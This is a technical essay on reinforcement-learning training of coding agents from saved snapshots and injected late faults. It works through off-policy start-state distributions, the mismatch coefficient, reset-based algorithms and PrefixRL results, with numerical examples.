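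The argument for practising on late faults is that some situations arise only late in a trajectory. At turn 50, the agent has a long history to search, a dozen edited files that a careless repair could damage, and few turns left. An agent that always encounters a dead server at turn 3 never has to decide whether a repair is worth the remaining time. Snapshots let the agent practise these situations without replaying the earlier turns, and the reward follows soon after the decision.

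On the other hand, trying a mirror is the right response at turn 3 as well as at turn 50. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had recovered from an error recovered more easily from later errors of the same type in the same run, but it found little evidence of a benefit for other types. Those agents could still see their earlier recovery in the context, so the result makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that early training carries over to late faults. Early practice also covers the period when most of an agent's own mistakes begin. In experiments with PrefixRL, which starts training partway through earlier attempts, transfer was slower from very long prefixes. In the mathematics experiments with R³, removing the starting points farthest from the answer did the most harm.

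Training on a mixture of early and late faults is the safest choice while it is unknown which teach more, especially if the trainer selects states by how uncertain their outcomes are and repeats the selection as the agent improves.

Snapshots would make a direct test practical. With 21,000 turns, a trainer could run 100 groups of 16 continuations from turn 50, or about 26 groups from turn 10. One agent would train only on the late groups, a second only on the early ones, and a third on both, with the same kind of fault and similar starting success rates. All three would then attempt new tasks from turn 1, with the fault early, late or absent.

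The runs without a fault matter because an agent trained to repair things may interfere with work that was going well. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the runs that a recovery step rescues separately from those it ruins, since an average can hide both. In *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), a second model undid the agent's last action whenever it predicted failure, and one agent's success rate on a question-answering test fell from 64% to 38%.

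The most informative result would be how well the agent trained on early faults handles late ones. If it repairs faults at turn 50 as well as the agent trained on them, the trainer can teach this kind of repair at turn 3 and use snapshots only for faults whose solution depends on earlier turns.

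## What changes when training starts from states the agent did not reach

A state is *off-policy* if a person, another model or an older version of the agent reached it. Training from off-policy states can make the agent better at continuing from them without making it better at the whole task, which it has to do from turn 1 when deployed.

### Two objectives that can disagree

Let V_π(s) be the chance that an agent completes the task from state s when it follows *policy* π, its rule for choosing actions. If D is the distribution of true starting states, the agent's success rate in use is

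J_D(π) = Σ D(s) V_π(s)

A trainer who uses resets picks a different start-state distribution, μ, and trains the agent on

J_μ(π) = Σ μ(s) V_π(s)

Every full run that succeeds passes through some state at turn 50. J_D therefore equals the chance of reaching turn 50 with the run intact, multiplied by the average of V_π over the states the agent reaches there. Training from reference states at turn 50 drops the first factor and averages V_π over the reference states instead.

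Suppose late states are either tidy, with finished edits and accurate notes, or messy, with half-finished edits and outdated notes. In the reference trajectories, 90% of late states are tidy. In the agent's own runs, 30% are. The trainer has to choose between two versions of the agent, P and Q, which reach turn 50 equally often:

| Version | Success from tidy states | Success from messy states | Average in training (90% tidy) | Average in use (30% tidy) |
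|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 20% | 83% | 41% |
| Q | 70% | 60% | 69% | 63% |

P scores 14 points higher than the other version in training but 22 points lower in use. The two versions score the same when two thirds of the late states are tidy.

The conflict would disappear if one version could succeed from 90% of tidy states and 60% of messy ones, since it would beat both P and Q under either average. Kakade and Langford (2002) make the same point in general in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. A policy that acts optimally in every state maximizes both objectives, but if the learner has to choose from a restricted set of policies, the one that does best under μ may do badly under D. A model of fixed size that trains for a limited time is restricted in this way, so the choice of starting states can affect the result.

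### How late states become unrepresentative

The agent would seldom reach some reference states. For example, an experienced engineer might split the task into modules that the agent never creates. Practice at connecting those modules leaves the agent less time to practice working with the single large file it usually writes.

Even when the agent starts from familiar files, the conversation history can also be unfamiliar. If a stronger model wrote that history, the notes in it are usually right, so the agent earns its reward without checking them. It will then have learned to trust its own notes too, which may be wrong more often.

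Using only successful runs distorts the mix of starting states, even if the agent produced them all. If the agent behaves like P, 30% of its late states are tidy, but tidy states make up 66% of the late states in its successful runs (0.27 / 0.41). If every start came from those runs, P and Q would score 66% and 67%, and the trainer could hardly tell them apart. Choosing snapshots before a run's outcome is known avoids this bias.

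Snapshots also become outdated as the agent changes. Suppose 80% of the agent's late states are tidy after some training. P would then be the better version in use, at 76% against Q's 68%, but training from snapshots saved in the early weeks would still favour Q. Old states can therefore make the agent too cautious as well as too trusting.

### The mismatch coefficient

Kakade and Langford argued for resets. In one of their examples, an agent moves along a row of 50 states, and two of its three actions take it backward. If it acts at random from the far end, it needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. They proposed a *restart distribution* that spreads the starts over many states, so that the agent also practises in states it would otherwise rarely reach.

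They then calculated how much this can cost. Suppose training from μ has gone so far that no other policy has an average advantage of ε or more over the current one, in the states the current policy visits from μ. For a discounted version of J, they prove that

J_D(π\*) − J_D(π) ≤ ε / (1 − γ)² × max over s of d\*(s) / μ(s)

Here π\* is an optimal policy, γ is the discount, and d\*(s) is the share of time π\* spends in state s when it begins at the true start, with later steps counting for less. The last factor, called the *mismatch coefficient*, is large if training rarely starts from a state that an optimal agent often visits.

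The example of P and Q shows the effect if the rest of the task is treated as a single decision, which removes the discount. Suppose the best possible success rates are 90% from tidy states and 60% from messy ones. Messy states make up 70% of late states in use and 10% in training, so the coefficient is 0.7 / 0.1 = 7. P falls 4 points short of the best possible average in training (83% against 87%) and 28 points short in use (41% against 69%), exactly seven times as much. Equal numbers of tidy and messy starts would lower the coefficient to 1.4. With no messy starts, it would be infinite, and success in training would not guarantee any level of success from messy states.

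The formula uses the states an optimal agent would reach, not those the current agent reaches. If an excellent agent would keep its work tidy, tidy reference states are good places to practise. Kakade and Langford suggest choosing μ from prior knowledge of where an optimal policy goes. P fails in use because the agent's first 50 turns are still far from optimal. Starting every run at turn 50 does nothing to improve those turns, and their states get no weight in μ, so the coefficient for the whole task is infinite.

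For a 60-turn task, a natural choice is 1 − γ = 1/60, which makes 1 / (1 − γ)² equal to 3,600. The bound shows which factors matter, but it is far too loose to predict a success rate.

### Returning only to states the learner has reached

*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) studies resets only to states the learner has already visited. The learner can use these resets during training, but its final policy has to work without them.

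The SimGolf algorithm runs its current policy from the true start, then returns to each state on that run and repeats the same action many times to sample what can happen next. Averaging these outcomes gives a direct estimate of the action's value. A learner that sees only one outcome can't easily separate the error in its estimate from the randomness of the environment, and earlier algorithms needed stronger assumptions to handle this.

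Mhammedi and colleagues prove that SimGolf comes within ε of the best possible total reward after a number of episodes that grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

H⁵ C² log(|𝒬| / δ) / ε⁴

H is the number of steps in the task and δ is the allowed chance of failure. 𝒬 is a set of candidate value functions, which must include the correct one. C measures how well a single distribution could cover the states that all possible policies reach. The number of states does not appear, so the result applies even when the learner almost never sees the same state twice.

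This result proves that learning is possible but does not provide a practical method. With H = 60 and ε = 0.1, the factor H⁵ / ε⁴ alone is about 8 trillion, and no one knows an efficient way to run SimGolf. Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that the same assumptions would not be enough for learning without resets, but they have not proved it.

The paper's more practical algorithm, RVFS, includes a check that would suit an ageing archive of saved states. It runs the current policy from those states and tests whether its value estimates still hold in the states it reaches. When a test fails, RVFS adds the state and action where it failed to the set of restart points and refits the estimates.

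For language models, *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) relates the value of resets to what the model can already do. Unless training strongly penalizes departures from the original model, the running time of any algorithm in the paper's framework depends on how rarely that model produces a near-optimal response. For the chain of ten two-way choices, that factor is 1,024. With resets and some further assumptions, the running time depends instead on how rarely the model makes each individual choice correctly, and the factor is 2. Even with resets, the model must have some chance of taking the right next step.

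### When a good spread of starts is not enough

The theory is less encouraging for methods like GRPO, which change the policy directly, than for SimGolf, which learns by estimating values. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) consider a learner that has to find the best policy in a given set, which may not contain an optimal one. They construct tasks in which the number of runs the learner needs grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the restart distribution covers every reachable state well, with no policy visiting any state more than six times as often as training starts there.

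Their construction relies on starts that could never occur in a real run. One sequence of actions earns a reward of 1 from the true start. After the first step, the restart distribution draws its starts from three kinds of state:

- A quarter lie on the correct path.
- A quarter look just like those but are unreachable from the true start, and the reward for the last action is reversed there.
- Half follow an earlier mistake, after which the reward is a coin flip whatever the learner does.

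From these starts, the correct sequence earns 1/4 + 0 + 1/4 = 1/2 on average. The same sequence with its last action changed earns 0 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Any other sequence leads to the coin flip and also averages 1/2. The learner therefore cannot tell from the rewards which sequence is right, and it cannot sort the states by appearance because it almost never sees the same one twice.

Adding impossible states can cancel out the information in the real ones. Faulty snapshots, such as sandboxes restored with packages missing, pose a milder form of this risk.

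Krishnamurthy and colleagues also examine Policy Search by Dynamic Programming, an older algorithm that learns the last step first and then works backward, much like a reverse curriculum. In a two-step example, two choices for the last step look almost equally good from the restart states, one of which is unreachable. If the algorithm happens to pick the wrong one, it trains the first step to suit that choice and gets that step wrong too. Even when every restart state is reachable, the amount of training needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of steps. The algorithm avoids this if, for any policy in the set it searches, the set also contains one that takes the best action in every state, given that the original policy is followed afterward.

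The worst cases do not necessarily resemble coding tasks. If the learner has a well-spread restart distribution and can also return to any individual state it has seen, it can learn efficiently in tasks with endless different observations but only a few underlying situations, including the constructions above. By trying repeatedly from one state, it can identify the underlying situation even when the observation does not reveal it. A trainer with snapshots has both kinds of access, and gets this information by recording the success rate from each snapshot separately instead of only the average over all of them.

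### PrefixRL

The strongest evidence that off-policy starts can improve performance from the true start comes from Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*. Their method, PrefixRL, trains a language model on mathematics problems that it almost never solves:

1. The trainer samples solutions from the original model until it has one correct solution for each of 1,000 hard problems. The main model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that had first learned from worked reasoning examples, had failed all of these problems in 512 attempts.
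2. The trainer cuts each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length and adds each partial solution to the question.
3. The model trains on the resulting 3,000 problems and the 1,000 original ones, with eight attempts per problem and a reward for a correct final answer.
4. The trainer *masks* the prefix, which means leaving it out of the learning update. The model still reads the prefix, but learns only from what it writes afterwards.

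The solutions came from the model itself, but they were so rare that they count as far off-policy. Setlur and colleagues also tried learning from them directly. When they trained the model to imitate the solutions before reinforcement learning, its answers became less varied, and the share of problems it could solve in 64 tries began to fall after about 100 updates. Including the solutions in the reinforcement learning update, with weights to correct for their rarity, made training unstable.

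PrefixRL reached the same accuracy as imitation followed by reinforcement learning, the strongest alternative, with about half the compute, including the compute used to find the correct solutions. With equal compute, its final accuracy on the original training problems, without prefixes, was 45 percentage points higher for Llama and 30 points higher for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Llama's success rate on a single try also rose on competition problems outside the training set, from 38.2% to 61.3% on the 2025 AIME and from 29.2% to 49.4% on the 2025 HMMT.

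A quarter of the training problems had no prefix, so these results do not show how much the model learned from the prefixed ones alone. Setlur and colleagues tested that by training only on prefixed problems. Accuracy rose first near the prefix lengths used in training, then at shorter ones, and finally on the bare questions. They call this *back-generalization*. It was slower when all the prefixes were very long, but the gain was measurable after 800 updates.

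One possible explanation is that the model learns to finish from certain intermediate states and sometimes reaches those states by itself. Setlur and colleagues found evidence that training from late states can also change how the model begins its answers. On one problem, about 90% of its answers to prefixed questions at first mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which appeared in over half of the prefixes. During training, the model gradually replaced that approach with one based on a theorem of Dirichlet, which it had used less than 2% of the time. The same shift appeared at the beginning of its answers to the question without a prefix, although it had never trained on that version.

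Transfer depended on how closely the problems were related. In another experiment, the model trained on a question about a sports league's schedule, with a solved question about friendships in its context. Both questions are about networks. Given four tries, it solved the league question 63% of the time and the friendship question, which it had not trained on, 60% of the time. Training on the league question alone gave 18%. Putting an unrelated geometry problem in the context did not produce a similar gain. These experiments used only a handful of problems, so they suggest how back-generalization works but don't establish how common it is.

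### Prefixes from another model

A reference trajectory for a coding agent will often come from a different model than the one being trained. Setlur and colleagues trained Llama on partial solutions by Qwen, and it did about as well as when it trained on its own. Llama's solutions helped Qwen noticeably less. Llama was the weaker model, so its correct solutions were harder to find and probably contained fewer useful ideas. The quality of the prefix may therefore matter more than whether its style is familiar to the model.

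However, back-generalization was less reliable with another model's prefixes. When Llama trained only on Qwen prefixes that were mostly long, its accuracy on questions without a prefix improved little, even after 800 updates. It did improve when the prefixes covered a wider range of lengths.

For a 60-turn task, cuts between 40% and 80% would fall between turns 24 and 48. A start at turn 50 is later than any prefix in the main experiments, so a trainer who used only such starts would be in the range where transfer was slowest. But to handle late faults, the agent only needs to apply a repair learned from a reference state at turn 50 to its own state at turn 50, rather than transfer it back to turn 1. The experiments did not measure this kind of transfer between different states at the same stage of a task.

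They also involved no tools. A mathematics prefix is only text, so the model can reconsider any line of it, whereas a coding agent that has overwritten a file cannot recover it by reconsidering its plan.

### What the consistency theorem assumes

Setlur and colleagues prove that PrefixRL does not change the goal of training. Any policy that maximizes the total score on prefixed and original problems also maximizes the score on the original problems alone. This seems to contradict the example of P and Q, but the proof shows why it does not:

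1. The best possible success rate on a prefixed problem cannot exceed the best possible rate on the original, because a model could write the prefix itself and continue from there.
2. By assumption, every saved solution is correct, and the model is able to represent a policy that reproduces all of them. That policy succeeds every time, with or without a prefix.
3. The maximum total score is therefore a perfect score on every problem. A policy that achieves it must also be perfect on the original problems.

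The theorem describes the policy that training would find if it reached the maximum score. Neither P nor Q has a perfect score, and the theorem does not determine which of two imperfect policies training favours before then. The theorem also requires the original problems to be in the training mixture. Without them, a policy could finish every prefix perfectly and still fail when it starts from the question alone.

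A second theorem bounds how quickly a related algorithm approaches the best policy. The bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of samples needed to find each correct solution, so it is not much worse for solutions that take 1,000 tries to find than for those that take 100. But this algorithm estimates values and can restart from any point in a solution, while the experiments used simpler updates and a fixed set of prefixes.

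The consistency theorem requires correct solutions, so it does not cover prefixes from failed runs. If the agent deleted an important file at turn 12, the best possible success rate from turn 50 might be 40%, or zero. A weaker argument still applies: if the model can represent one policy that is optimal from every start, true or restored, then any policy that maximizes the total must also be optimal from each of them. But this condition assumes that P and Q do not conflict, so the argument offers little reassurance about a real agent.

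The first step of the proof fails when the agent uses tools, even for successful runs, because the agent can repeat the commands in a prefix but cannot choose the server's replies. If a download at turn 20 works only one time in ten, starting from a snapshot taken after it has worked may give a better chance of success than any policy has from turn 1. The weaker argument also covers this case, under the same demanding condition.

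An injected fault creates a further difficulty because it changes how the environment behaves after the reset. Suppose the agent can make a backup copy of a package before it needs the server. The backup raises its chance of success by 50 points if the server fails, but lowers it by 3 points if the server works, because making the copy takes time. If the server fails in half of the training continuations but only 1% of real runs, making the backup raises the average success rate by 23.5 points in training and lowers it by about 2.5 points in real runs. No policy can be best in both settings, however capable the model is.

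A distorted fault rate in training mainly affects what the agent does before it notices the fault. Once the server returns an error, the right response no longer depends on how often servers fail, although how long the agent should keep retrying still depends on the mix of temporary and permanent faults. Placing the fault at the first call after the reset therefore limits the distortion.

### Remedies

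Masking the prefix keeps the agent from copying another model's actions and avoids the instability that Setlur and colleagues found. It doesn't change which states the agent practises from, so in the example P would still beat Q by 14 points in training.

Mixing in true starts gives the agent some practice on the early turns. Kakade and Langford suggested giving part of the weight in μ to the true start, and PrefixRL uses one original problem for every three prefixed ones. With PrefixRL's ratio in the tidy-and-messy example, P would still beat Q in training, 78% to 68%. If each turn has a 2% chance of spoiling the run, 36% of the runs from turn 1 reach turn 50, so only about 11% of the late practice comes from the agent's own states. Q would win only if at least 64% of the rollouts started at turn 1, which would give up much of the saving from resets.

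Taking fresh snapshots lets the agent practise from states it currently reaches, and uses fewer turns than running every episode from the start. With the same 2% chance, reaching turn 50 once takes about 87 turns, so a new snapshot and 16 ten-turn continuations take about 247. That is about 55% more than the 160 turns needed when reusing an old snapshot. To decide when to refresh the snapshots, the trainer can compare the agent's success rates from old and new ones. If it succeeds from 80% of the old snapshots but only 45% of the new ones, the old ones no longer represent the states it reaches.

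If the agent never reaches turn 50, the trainer has to start from reference states and can gradually replace them with the agent's own states as it begins to reach that turn by itself. The trainer should probably keep some reference states, because the agent's early work should become tidier with training, and the mismatch coefficient depends on the states that a very good agent visits.

*Depth Before Breadth* and Go-Explore both finish with full-length runs, which train the agent on the mix of late states that its own early turns produce. These runs contain few late faults, so the agent may lose the repairs it practised earlier if this final stage is long. A small share of restored faults should therefore remain in the training.

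Only full-length tests measure J_D. If 36% of runs reach turn 50, about 73 of 200 test runs of each version would get that far. The 22-point difference between P and Q would then have a standard error of about 8 points, which is small enough to show that the version with the better training score is the worse one to deploy.
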